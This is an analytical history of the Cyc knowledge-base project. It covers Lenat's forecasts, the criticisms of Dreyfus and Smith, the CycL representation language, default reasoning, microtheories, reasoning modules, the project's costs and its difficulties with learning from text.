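The paper includes a graph of the three methods. Hand entry adds knowledge at a fairly steady rate. Reading starts more slowly but speeds up as the program learns, so it eventually overtakes hand entry. Discovery speeds up too, and it is the only method left when there is nobody to learn from.

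A simple model shows what this forecast requires. Suppose people enter c statements a year, and a program with K statements can learn aK more each year by reading. Reading overtakes hand entry when

aK > c, or K > c/a

The outcome depends on how many new statements per year each stored statement helps the program learn. If that number is large, the team can stop entering statements by hand early, but if it is tiny, they can never stop.

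In 1989 Lenat reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, when it would begin to learn mostly on its own and from texts. He joked that machines would learn on "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project started.

Adding the last 45 million entries in four and a half years would mean adding ten million a year. For reading to overtake hand entry at 50 million entries, it would have to add one new entry a year for every five already stored (*a* = 0.2). Nobody had measured such a rate. The schedule also implied that the rate of entry would rise about a hundredfold from its average of roughly 100,000 a year, although the 1987 graph had shown that rate as nearly constant.

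Lenat had reasons to expect faster progress. He reported that the basic terms were converging, so each new fact took less work to enter. Cyc also guessed values when someone copied and edited a record, and flagged possible conflicts and gaps. The article gives no figures to show that entry was getting easier. Even if it was, that would leave open whether the program could learn from ordinary text, where nobody has chosen the right terms for it in advance.

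### Bodies and meanings

Some critics doubted that written statements could capture common sense at all. Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, argued in his 1991 article *Intelligence without Representation* that researchers should begin with machines that could sense and move in the real world. He thought sensing and moving were the harder part, because evolution had taken far longer to produce capable animals than to get from them to human language and reasoning. His robots had layers of simple connections between sensors and motors, and no central description of their surroundings. David Chapman, who worked in the same laboratory, summarized the idea as "the world is its own best representation", a phrase that Dreyfus quotes.

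Lenat accepted in 1989 that a robot might acquire common sense through experience. Researchers would have to work out which instincts and abilities people are born with, build them into a machine with the right sort of body, and let it bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He called this the "100% Natural Approach", but he chose to enter the initial knowledge by hand, which he regarded as engineering. He thought either route would produce a program that could then learn from graded reading and questions, much as a pupil does.

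Cyc could also be useful without moving like a person. In his talk on common sense, Lenat said that AI should amplify people's minds as cars and microphones had amplified their legs and voices. He and Feigenbaum proposed to describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for a program to understand these things in people. By this standard, Cyc would have to be able to work out why a thirsty person looks for water, without feeling thirst itself.

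Dreyfus replied with one of Lenat's own examples. Mary sees a dog in a window and wants it. If the next sentence says she presses her nose up against "it", the word must refer to the window rather than the dog. Dreyfus thought that readers understand this by imagining themselves in her place, with a body that has to get close to the glass. A programmer could write a rule about noses and windows, but other sentences would depend on other things people can do, and Dreyfus saw no reason to expect a complete set of rules.

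A television series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, presented Lenat's and Dreyfus's opposing views in alternating interviews. It used the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, to counter Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. Madeleine had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body, feelings and a lifetime of conversation, all of which may have helped her understand the books. He was right that her case does not prove a computer could learn in the same way. But it does show that someone can acquire common sense without sight or skilled hands, which counts against the stronger versions of his claim.

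Dreyfus's stronger argument was about skill. Giving a present takes a sense of timing. In a society where people exchange gifts, returning an identical object at once can be an insult, and a person who knows the customs well can invent a new kind of gift that everybody accepts. Cyc could contain rules about insults and delays and still fail to understand the new gift. But Dreyfus admitted that nobody had proved the problem insoluble. His argument would also apply to a program that learned about gifts only by reading, so we can't use it to choose between entering knowledge by hand and having a program learn it from text.

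Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a different objection. In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a longer version of *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, followed by his critique, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Smith complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went from broad intuitions about knowledge straight to a plan for entering it, with too little theory in between. He thought they had neglected how the meaning of a statement depends on its use and on the situation of whoever uses it. For example, someone could copy a shop-door note that says "back in ten minutes" into a database exactly and still not know when the shop will open.

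Lenat and Feigenbaum had given a general answer to such objections in 1987, arguing that people would learn which theory a large program needed by building it. In the case of the shop note, a builder can discover the problem by trying to use the database, then add the time at which the owner wrote the note. Cyc's builders did later attach contexts to their assertions, so the method could lead to better theory. But adding context repairs only a particular kind of statement. It does not explain what connects any of the program's symbols to the things they stand for, which was the larger question behind Smith's critique.

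### Why by hand?

Even someone who rejects all these objections can doubt that people had to type in the starting knowledge. The argument for it went roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour requires a great deal of knowledge, including general knowledge.
2. Learning depends on what the learner already knows.
3. A nearly empty program will therefore learn slowly.
4. People must supply its starting knowledge by hand.

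The fourth statement doesn't follow from the other three. A program that learns slowly might still acquire enough knowledge with more examples, a faster machine or a better initial structure. In the simple model above, a program that started with Eurisko's ten thousand entries and learned at a rate of 0.2 would take about 43 years to reach 50 million without any hand entry. Doubling the rate would halve that time. On these assumptions, hand entry isn't necessary, though saving several decades is an excellent reason to do it.

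Lenat and Feigenbaum could fairly reply that the model is too optimistic, because AM and Eurisko stopped making useful discoveries instead of continuing slowly. But those programs are poor evidence about learning in general. They learned mostly from their own experiments with mathematics, spaceships and circuits. Neither had a large supply of outside text or pictures, so their stall doesn't show what a program would learn from such material.

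Infants are the obvious counterexample, and the 1987 paper discusses them. The authors answered that evolution has given newborns a brain structure suited to learning useful facts about the world, and senses that pick out edges, shapes and movement. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks children start from nothing, but it also means that a suitable structure can take the place of a large set of explicit statements at the start. The authors considered the question beyond the scope of their paper, and probably of twentieth-century science.

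Their more direct evidence was the state of the technology. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues wrote that an encyclopedia on a computer would be of little use because AI programs could extract almost nothing from raw text. This observation and the 1987 paper's remark about the speed of hand entry were reasonable at the time and justified starting by hand, but they could not show that hand entry would remain the best way. The argument that reading needs prior knowledge also left open how a program might acquire that knowledge.

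Lenat tried to close this gap in 1995 with two example sentences. In the first, the police arrest some demonstrators because "they" feared violence, and in the second, because "they" advocated violence. "They" probably means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. If so, a program could not pick up the necessary knowledge from patterns in text. But he offered the examples without an experiment, and he had in mind the methods of his day.

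The team's own method gives a reason for doubt. The researchers found common sense by reading ordinary sentences and asking what would have to be true for them to make sense. Writers rarely state that the dead do not react to news, but their stories are consistent with it. Text therefore contains evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down, though it was not yet clear whether a machine could use that evidence as the researchers did.

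Lenat could decide to start without settling this. In *Doug Lenat*, he asks how many people ever get even a "2-10% chance" of dramatically changing how the world works, and advises anyone who does to take it. Dreyfus says that by the time of the television series, Lenat put Cyc's chance of success at 60 per cent.

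## How Cyc represents knowledge and reasons with it

Like Eurisko, Cyc at first represented a concept as a record with slots, which AI researchers usually call a frame. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described Cyc's frames in a 1990 book on the project, and CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research literature, gives their example for Texas.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| capital | Austin |
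| residents | Doug, Guha, Mary |
| stateOf | United States of America |

The main advantage of frames was speed. To find the capital of Texas, the program goes to the record for Texas and reads one slot, without searching through anything else.

### Why slots were not enough

A slot entry links two things, such as Texas and Austin, but much of common sense does not fit that pattern. In 1995 Lenat listed five kinds of statement that had proved awkward to express this way and gave the examples below.

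| Kind of statement | Example | Difficulty for a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among three or more things | Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio | A slot for Austin links it to one other thing at a time |
| Beliefs and wishes | Israel believes the US wanted Arafat to get the Nobel Peace Prize | The belief is a whole statement, and it may be false |
| Statements about "all" and "some" | Every married person married someone | There is no particular spouse to enter |
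| Statements about other statements | An expert entered most of the meningitis rules in 1975 | A slot entry has no slots of its own |
| Statements tied to a situation | Drivers need not make eye contact when they talk | The entry has no place for the situation |

The team at first tried to patch the frames. To represent statements about statements, it added records called see-units, each describing one slot of another record, such as the residents slot of Texas. It also added a logical language on top of the frames to handle sentences like "Bill is either a terrific fisherman or a terrific liar", which don't provide a single fact to put in a slot.

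Eventually logic became the main language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, date the change to the late 1980s, but the 1990 book still described the language as basically frame-based, so the transition probably took several years. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and the two men finished their article a month before Lenat died. They use a pair of sentences to show what logic can express. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but all Swedes share a king and they do not share a mother. In logic the order of the words "some" and "every" makes the difference:

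- There is some x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is some x such that x is y's mother.

### Reading CycL

CycL, the language of Cyc's knowledge base, writes each statement as a list in brackets with the relation first. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus, whose group at Northwestern University uses Cyc's knowledge, calls this a Lisp-style syntax (Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, explains it for newcomers). Here are three simplified examples:

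```
(#$isa #$Fido #$Dog)

(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)

(#$implies
   (#$and (#$isa ?X #$Person)
          (#$parentOf ?X ?Y))
   (#$loves ?X ?Y))
```

The first assertion states that Fido is a dog, and the second that every dog is a mammal. The third is a rule: if X is a person and a parent of Y, then X loves Y. Names that begin with #$ are constants, which each stand for one thing, kind or relation, and those that begin with a question mark are variables, which can stand for anything. The remaining examples omit the #$ for readability.

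The relation isa connects a thing to a kind, while genls (from "generalization") connects a kind to a broader kind. If someone entered (isa Dog Mammal) instead of (genls Dog Mammal), Cyc would treat the species itself as a mammal and could infer that the species has a mother.

An assertion with genls works like a rule because it lets the program conclude that any dog is also a mammal. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) describes other relations that replace whole rules, which makes common patterns shorter to write. CycL can also build new names from existing ones, so (LiquidForm Nitrogen) refers to liquid nitrogen without anyone having to create a separate constant for it.

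Questions use the same notation. According to Cycorp's glossary, if a sentence has no open variables, the inference engine tries to prove it. If the sentence has one, as in (isa ?WHAT CanadianProvince), the engine looks for constants that would make it true, and returns Manitoba, Quebec and the other provinces.

The genls links form an ontology with the concept Thing at the top. Stating a fact at a higher level saves work. If someone enters the fact that two different horses do not share a leg, a software tool helps them generalize "horse" to "physical object" and "leg" to "physical part". This gives the much more useful rule that different physical objects do not share physical parts. Generalizing further would be a mistake, since two objects can share an owner or a price.

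Lenat and Marcus describe an even larger saving. To work out that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse, Cyc must be able to infer that no moose is a mouse. With 10,000 kinds of living things, there are about 50 million pairs of kinds, far too many to enter separately. The team connected Cyc to the biologists' classification of species and added a single rule: if neither of two kinds is a subdivision of the other, assume that nothing belongs to both. CycL can express this rule because its variables can stand for kinds as well as individuals.

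A poor ontology makes the knowledge base longer but does not ruin it. Lenat liked to tell a story about the Japanese Electronic Dictionary Research project, which divided everything into things with souls and things without. It put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second, so the team had to state twice that trees need water, once for each kind.

### Events as objects

"John gave Mary a book" can be written with a three-place relation, as (gave John Mary Book1). But if somebody later adds that it happened last August, the relation has no place for the date. The team could define a four-place relation, but then someone might add that John gave Mary the book in the library, or that it was a birthday present.

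Cyc instead treats the event as an object in its own right, an approach the philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed for sentences about actions. In simplified CycL, the sentence becomes:

```
(isa Giving1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving1 John)
(recipient Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
```

Adding more details means adding more assertions about Giving1, without changing the existing four. Rules can also apply to the event at different levels of generality. Cyc might use a rule about all events to infer that Giving1 happened at some time, even if no one has entered the date, and a rule about giving to infer that Mary had the book afterwards.

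The result looks a lot like one of the old frames, with Giving1 as the concept and giver, recipient and objectGiven as its slots. Frames could therefore have represented relations among three or more things, with an extra record for each relation. The other items on Lenat's list were stronger reasons for changing to logic, especially the need to represent statements about what people believe and about other statements.

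### True by default

Most common-sense rules have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule "everyone has a mother who is a different, older person" must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because later information can't undo a conclusion. If all birds fly and Pingu is a bird, then Pingu flies. Adding that Pingu is a penguin and that penguins don't fly produces a contradiction.

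Cyc at first attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. Lenat explains in the 1995 article that the team gave this up because it became unmanageable. Nobody knew the real probabilities, so dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, then adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to let one rule narrowly beat another.

Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default, which means that they hold unless there is a better reason to think otherwise. In the penguin example, it has two arguments:

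- Pingu is a bird, and birds fly by default, so Pingu flies.
- Pingu is a penguin, and penguins by default do not fly, so Pingu does not fly.

Cyc keeps both arguments and compares them using further rules about which to prefer. One of these rules favours the more specific argument. Since penguins are a kind of bird, Cyc prefers the second argument. If someone then entered that Pingu had boarded an aeroplane, a still more specific argument could reverse the answer again.

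Lenat and Marcus apply the same method to a man called Fred, who lives in the Basque city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does. In their example, however, most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so the argument for Basque is preferred. Hardly anyone in the world speaks Basque, which is a weak argument that Fred does not, but the argument about Vitoria overrides it for the same reason.

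Defaults let a program reach sensible conclusions from incomplete information, but a missing assertion can then produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. Clive Thompson's 2001 article about Cyc in the magazine *Lingua Franca*, partly reprinted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, gives an example. Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it into slag. It had an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and it applied this to the statue as well as the metal. Nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

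The fix is to add one more assertion, preferably about everything whose identity depends on its shape, so that it also covers bells and bicycles. The team entered a similar distinction for cutting. One of Lenat's 1995 examples is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Often, though, the builders could discover such a gap only when Cyc gave a silly answer, as with the missing rules in expert systems.

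### Microtheories

Defaults cannot resolve every conflict. "Ronald Reagan is president of the United States" was true in 1985 and false in 1995, and neither statement is an exception to the other. Cyc therefore places every assertion in at least one microtheory, a context in which it holds:

```
(ist Year1985Mt (presidentOf USA Reagan))
(ist Year1995Mt (not (presidentOf USA Reagan)))
```

The relation ist means "is true in". Microtheories can also hold what a group of people believes. The statement that Jesus is the son of God belongs in a microtheory for Christian belief, and its denial belongs in one for Islamic belief. Cyc can reason within either without determining which is correct. Similarly, it can name several Jedi when reasoning in the *Star Wars* microtheory and answer that there are none when reasoning in the real-world one.

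Microtheories inherit assertions from broader ones. The microtheory for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from those for hockey, Canadian sports, professional sports and the period since 1900. Inheritance keeps assertions short, because no rule of hockey has to specify the century and the country. It also speeds up reasoning within a microtheory, because all its assertions share the same assumptions.

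Moving an assertion to another microtheory takes more care. One of Lenat's standard examples is that you can usually see other people's noses. This assertion belongs in a context that assumes, among other things, that there is enough light. To use it in a context that doesn't share this assumption, Cyc has to add the assumption as a condition, so the assertion becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see other people's noses". In total darkness the condition fails, so the assertion doesn't contradict the fact that you can't see anything.

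In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had asked only for local consistency, and microtheories gave "local" a definite meaning. When a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can identify the assumptions behind each assertion and put the two in different contexts. Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts, as well as functions for creating others as needed.

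All this made data entry harder, because the person entering a fact now had to choose where it belonged as well as how to phrase it. Jordi Conesa and two colleagues, who studied a version of Cyc for researchers in 2010, wrote that this could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. Some microtheories were 50 levels down in the hierarchy.

### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through an example that uses most of these ideas. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Call the parent Tom and the daughter Ada. The situation, once someone has translated it into logic, consists of the following facts:

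- Tom is a person, and Ada is his daughter.
- There is an event in which Ada walks, and Tom sees it.
- There is no earlier event in which Ada walks.

None of them mentions smiling. To connect them to the question, Cyc needs six assertions of common sense, all true by default:

1. People love their children.
2. It makes people happy to learn that a person they love has accomplished something significant.
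3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment for people.
5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
6. A person's daughter is one of that person's children.

The procedure in the article is to assume the opposite of the conclusion and look for a contradiction. The engine therefore assumes that Tom isn't smiling. By assertion 3, nothing has made him happy. By assertion 2, at least one of three things is then false: that Tom loves Ada, that she has accomplished something significant, or that he has found out about it. The engine checks each in turn. Assertions 6 and 1 establish that he loves her, assertion 4 that she has accomplished something, and assertion 5 that he knows what she is doing. All three are true, which contradicts the assumption that Tom isn't smiling, so Cyc has an argument that he is.

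Cyc keeps a record of every step and where each assertion came from, and it can turn the record into stilted but readable English. For this question, the justification could read as follows:

1. Ada is Tom's daughter. A person's daughter is one of that person's children. Therefore, Ada is Tom's child.
2. People love their children. Therefore, Tom loves Ada.
3. Ada is walking and has not walked before. A first step is a significant accomplishment. Therefore, Ada has accomplished something significant.
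4. Tom sees Ada walking. People who see an event know who is doing what. Therefore, Tom knows that Ada is walking.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy. Therefore, Tom is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy. Therefore, Tom is smiling.

If the answer is wrong, a person can go down this list, find the bad assertion and correct it.

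The example also shows how easily people leave things out. Assertion 4 is about people, but there is no assertion that Ada is a person, so Cyc would need another assertion that people's children are people. There is also no assertion that Tom knows this is her first step. If he had been away for a month, he might think she had been walking for weeks. Readers fill in both points without noticing.

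Even with the gaps closed, the conclusion is only probable. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that errors become more likely in long chains of statements that are each only usually true. If each of the six assertions holds in 95 per cent of cases and the exceptions are independent, all six hold together about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). They write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step were 99 per cent reliable, all hundred would hold only 37 per cent of the time. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, and Cyc can look for counterarguments. But Cyc no longer uses certainty numbers, so it has no general way to calculate how much confidence a long argument deserves.

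### Expressiveness, speed and completeness

Six assertions are easy to search, but Cyc has tens of millions, and Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from all of them could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Working back from the question helps, but the search can still be too large. If ten rules could apply at every step, there would be a million possible chains of six steps.

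No such system can combine a language expressive enough for whatever people want to say with an engine that is both fast and complete. A complete engine can derive everything that follows from what the program contains.

The usual choice is to restrict the language. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between pairs of things, much as the Texas frame does. It can answer many questions quickly because it can't express the difficult ones. First-order logic adds rules with "all" and "some". It has complete procedures, which will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from the facts and rules they are given. But if a statement doesn't follow, they may run forever, and there is no general way to find out in advance whether they will. In higher-order logic, where variables can also stand for properties and relations, no complete procedure is possible.

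Lenat kept the expressive language. He wrote in 1995 that the team "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency". This meant Cyc would sometimes fail to find an answer that followed from its own assertions, as people also do.

Lenat and Marcus justify this choice with everyday sentences, such as one about what Putin wants the United States to worry that China will do. They call the restricted languages "baby-talk". Their argument works for nested beliefs like these, but it is less clear that most of Cyc's contents need so much expressive power. Programmers later translated about 90 per cent of the ontology into first-order logic.

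### More than a thousand reasoning modules

Cyc's expressive language still needed a fast reasoning engine, and the team spent years looking for a single general one. Lenat and Marcus call this a trap. The team escaped it by dropping the requirement that people write knowledge in the same form the program uses to reason.

Cyc therefore has two levels. At the epistemological level, people read and write assertions in CycL. At the heuristic level, the program stores the same knowledge in whatever forms are quickest to work with, often several. Specialized reasoning modules use these forms, and each handles one type of problem much faster than a general method could.

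One module handles relations that pass along a chain, such as being located in something. Suppose people have entered six facts: Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, the United States is in North America, North America is on Earth, Earth is in the Solar System, and the Solar System is in the Milky Way. A general engine asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way would have to find and combine all six. The module works out in advance all 21 pairs in which one of these seven places contains another, then looks up the answer in one step. This takes more memory but saves a search each time someone asks.

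Other modules are narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, another recognizes quadratic equations and applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

The modules work on a question together:

1. All of them get a chance to look at the problem.
2. The most efficient one that can make progress does so.
3. It posts the result where the others can use it, so they now face a simpler problem.
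4. The process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

Modules also estimate how long they will take. Cyc interrupts a module that exceeds its estimate, and doesn't call one that would take too long for the application, such as a conversation with an impatient user. In 2007 Cyc had 1,097 of these modules, called "workers", along with four "tacticians" that chose among them and one "strategist" above the tacticians. Cycorp has published only outlines of how the tacticians and strategist make their choices.

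Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which it called when none of its other modules had made progress. The prover worked directly on the logic, so in principle it could attempt any problem. In a footnote to the 2023 article, Lenat writes that the team noticed that more than a million queries in a row, over decades, had reached the prover and timed out. They quietly turned it off about ten years before he wrote the footnote, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

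The prover might have answered some of the million questions with enough time, but the result shows that a method that works on everything in theory can contribute nothing within the time anyone is willing to wait. Lenat lost very little by giving up completeness, because Cyc had never had it in practice.

### Knowledge and control

Lenat and Feigenbaum's boldest claim was that intelligence requires no undiscovered method of control, because advice on how to reason is just more knowledge. Cyc's design supports this claim in some ways. Many of its modules use textbook methods, and the team did not discover a powerful new form of reasoning. The team also found in 2007 that six combinations of settings could answer almost all of its test queries, although a user could vary more than 150 settings for each query.

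The way the team added modules also resembles the 1987 plan to wait until Cyc was slow and then study how people avoid a long search. When Cyc reached the right answer too slowly in a new application, the team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to experts who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided all those steps. The module for balancing chemical equations came from this process.

The team's use of the experts' answers fits the claim less well. It often turned them into program code with its own way of storing information, rather than into assertions in CycL. The engine already had too much to reason about, and an assertion about how to balance an equation would have added to it. The argument for explicit knowledge had been that a program could examine, combine and correct it, which is harder to do with a module's code. Counting the modules as knowledge anyway would make the claim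 that knowledge is enough almost impossible to disprove, because every useful procedure would then count.

Forbus's group at Northwestern University draws on Cyc's knowledge for its own knowledge base, NextKB, but doesn't use Cyc's engine. According to the university's *NextKB* page, the group admires Cyc's reasoning but has built its own engine, FIRE, in which analogy is more basic than backward chaining. Lenat had thought analogy essential to avoiding exhaustion. Researchers who wanted to concentrate on analogy found Cyc's assertions useful but wanted a different method of control.

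Microtheories and modules are also a serious but incomplete answer to Dreyfus's objection that a program with more facts has more to search, because they let Cyc skip most of what it contains. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc is often too slow, even after decades of work on the problem. Lenat was probably right that there was no single secret algorithm to wait for, but he underestimated how much of the work would go into controlling the search.

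## What Cyc cost, promised and delivered, 1985–2026

In 1989 Lenat forecast that Cyc would soon learn mostly from texts, and he made similar forecasts for decades afterward. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long and critical history of the project, gathers many of them from papers, talks and interviews. The table compares the main ones with what happened.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 50 million entries by the end of 1994, then learning mostly from texts | About 1 million assertions in 1995, with people still entering them |
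| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Cyc remained a specialist product |
| 1991 | Reading becomes easier than hand entry at 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 | Cyc passed 10 million at some point between 2002 and 2016, and hand entry continued |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In a 2006 trial, about half the sentences were correct |
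| Late 1990s | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | Cyc did not become one |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | About 15 million in 2016 and 30 million in the 2020s |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | About 10 million more assertions by 2023, and still no independent learning |

The first forecast was too high by a factor of about fifty. The 2001 forecast relied on a new plan for internet volunteers to add ten million assertions in 2002 and more each year after that. Liu finds that the knowledge base doubled about every six years. At that rate it would reach 100 million assertions around 2032.

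Lenat also changed his mind about how much knowledge was enough. In 1989 he credited a six-year-old with roughly a billion assertions, but in 2001 he thought 100 million would match a typical person. By 2015, according to Liu, Cyc had 15 million and Lenat considered it 95 per cent of the way to learning for itself, which implied that it needed fewer than a million more. It had over 25 million by 2021, but in 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked each new assertion by hand.

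In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that one reason for taking Cyc to market was "the doneness of Cyc". He said that most of the remaining work concerned specialties such as finance and oncology. He was claiming that the general part was more or less complete, a weaker claim than saying Cyc was intelligent, but nobody outside the company could check even that. Some of his colleagues had earlier taken a view that was easier to defend, according to *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996). They thought that asking when Cyc would be complete was like asking when a person would be finished.

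### The price of an assertion

Nearly all counts of Cyc's contents come from Lenat and Cycorp, often through journalists. In 1995 Lenat wrote of a million assertions, while Whitten gave about 400,000 "significant" ones, so the totals depend heavily on what is counted. Stanford Magazine reported 1.5 million in 2002, after 600 person-years of work and $60 million. Metz (2016), in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, gave 15 million rules. *Douglas B. Lenat* (2023), an obituary circulated on a researchers' mailing list, gives more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 years of human labour. Liu compiled every available figure in a spreadsheet and arrived at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

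Dividing the money by the number of assertions gives the following costs per assertion. The middle row is the difference between the other two, and none of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Money spent | Assertions added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2002 | $60 million | 1.5 million | $40 |
| 2002 to the 2020s | $140 million | 28.5 million | $4.90 |
| Whole project | $200 million | 30 million | $6.70 |

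Liu estimates that each assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and 70 cents after 2015. The $5 estimate is hard to reconcile with Stanford Magazine's figures. Cycorp also states on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade alone. If so, the first million assertions cost about $100 each. By all these accounts, the project far exceeded the 1987 estimate of two person-centuries and $50 million. On Liu's totals, it took ten times the labour and four times the money.

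The time per assertion clearly fell, perhaps because Cyc's existing knowledge made it easier to add more, as Lenat had expected. Liu allows for this but also suggests a simpler explanation, that the later assertions were easier to write. Liu cites Lenat's estimate that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including getting it from an expert and testing it. Over the whole project, 2,000 person-years comes to about 8 minutes per assertion, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. On one of Cycorp's government projects, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms, or one every 36 seconds. These were facts such as the year someone founded a terrorist group, and recording them is a different task from working out when a melted statue stops being a statue.

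Separating the two explanations would require comparing the cost of the same kind of general rule in 1990 and in 2015. Cycorp has not published such a comparison.

### Why Cyc could not read

Turning CycL into English is fairly easy. Each constant is linked to an English word, and simple patterns put the words in order, so (genls Dog Mammal) becomes "Dogs are mammals." Cyc could do this by about 2000.

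The reverse is much harder because English is so ambiguous. When someone typed "skating boy" into one of Cycorp's data-entry forms, the program prompted them to choose between a boy who was skating and a boy who skated professionally. A person can settle this with a click, but a program reading by itself has to choose an interpretation for every word, pronoun and grammatical link in the sentence.

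Liu pieced together Cyc's methods for reading from scattered publications. From the fastest to the slowest, they were:

1. Look for telling words. A sentence with "al-Qaeda", "embassy" and "grenade" is probably about an attack.
2. Match a template. In "A was involved in kidnapping B", A is the culprit and B is the victim.
3. Match a template that depends on the kind of thing in it. "The heart of Baghdad" means its downtown, because Baghdad is a city.
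4. Work out the full grammar of the sentence and translate it into logic piece by piece.

The faster methods need common sense to catch their mistakes. Given "The police were involved in kidnapping investigations", the second template would label the investigations as the victims. Cyc could reject this if it had an assertion that only people and animals can be kidnap victims. Lenat expected a large knowledge base to provide this kind of help.

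Few results have been published. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could parse about 75 per cent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today* and translate most of those into CycL, as long as it already had all the proper names. They considered the translations as good as those their staff wrote by hand. If accurate, this was impressive for its time, but the condition about names excludes a lot of news.

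*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton et al., 2006) described a later system that combined grammatical and statistical methods and then used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its sentences correct. Checking this output might well save a person time over writing everything from scratch, but Cyc could not safely add it unsupervised, because false assertions would lead to false conclusions.

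In 2009 Samuel Sarjant and colleagues enlarged the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by 30 per cent. They used simple text patterns and the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles to propose new assertions, then used Cyc to filter out bad ones. This was real progress, but a fact box is already close to a database, so reading one does not require a program to follow a story or an argument.

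Liu searched the literature for English sentences that Cycorp had published with their CycL translations and found only four, one of which was "Bill Clinton sleeps." None of the four contained a metaphor, a joke or a serious ambiguity.

All this is awkward for Lenat's theory that a program needs common sense before it can read. By 2015 he thought Cyc had nearly enough, yet in their 2023 article he and Marcus still treated reading as an obstacle and conceded that language models often handled English better than Cyc did. Perhaps Cyc needed far more knowledge than Lenat thought, or perhaps translating English into logic is a separate problem that more assertions do little to solve. Liu suspects that much of what people say has no good equivalent in CycL.

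Cycorp may also have put too few people on language, one of the hardest problems in AI. Whitten's staff list from 1995 has thirteen current employees, of whom about four worked mainly on language.

### What outsiders could find out

In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed several reviews of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book on Cyc, followed by the authors' reply. The reviewers had to rely on the book's description of Cyc, which was a poor guide to what the system contained. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, complains that the book is hard to read and concentrates on the architecture. The most useful part of the exchange today is Guha and Lenat's concession that the most promising short-term uses of Cyc were "relatively 'mundane'" ones, such as smarter spreadsheets, better access to mixed databases, and marketing aimed at particular customers. Cyc's later customers mostly wanted things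 of this sort.

Vaughan Pratt, the Stanford computer scientist who doubted Lenat's approach, tried the program itself in 1994. He came with a list of questions, and Cyc's staff showed him what it could do. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, an email to a discussion list, summarizes his report. Cyc then had about half a million rules, and its knowledge was patchy:

- It classed bread as food, but had nothing to say that bread is not a drink.
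- It had the relative sizes of the planets, but not their actual sizes.
- It had the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue.
- It had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but no link between hunger and starvation.

The last gap probably explains Pratt's later remark to Stanford Magazine that Cyc did not know that people die without food. Cyc had both halves of the argument but not the link needed to join them. Pratt hardly got to his own questions because they were so obviously beyond the program.

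This was one short session with one visitor, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps were. It still matters because it tested whether Cyc could answer questions nobody had prepared for, which a general store of common sense is supposed to make possible. Finney found no sign that Cycorp had invited Pratt or anyone else back to see whether Cyc had improved.

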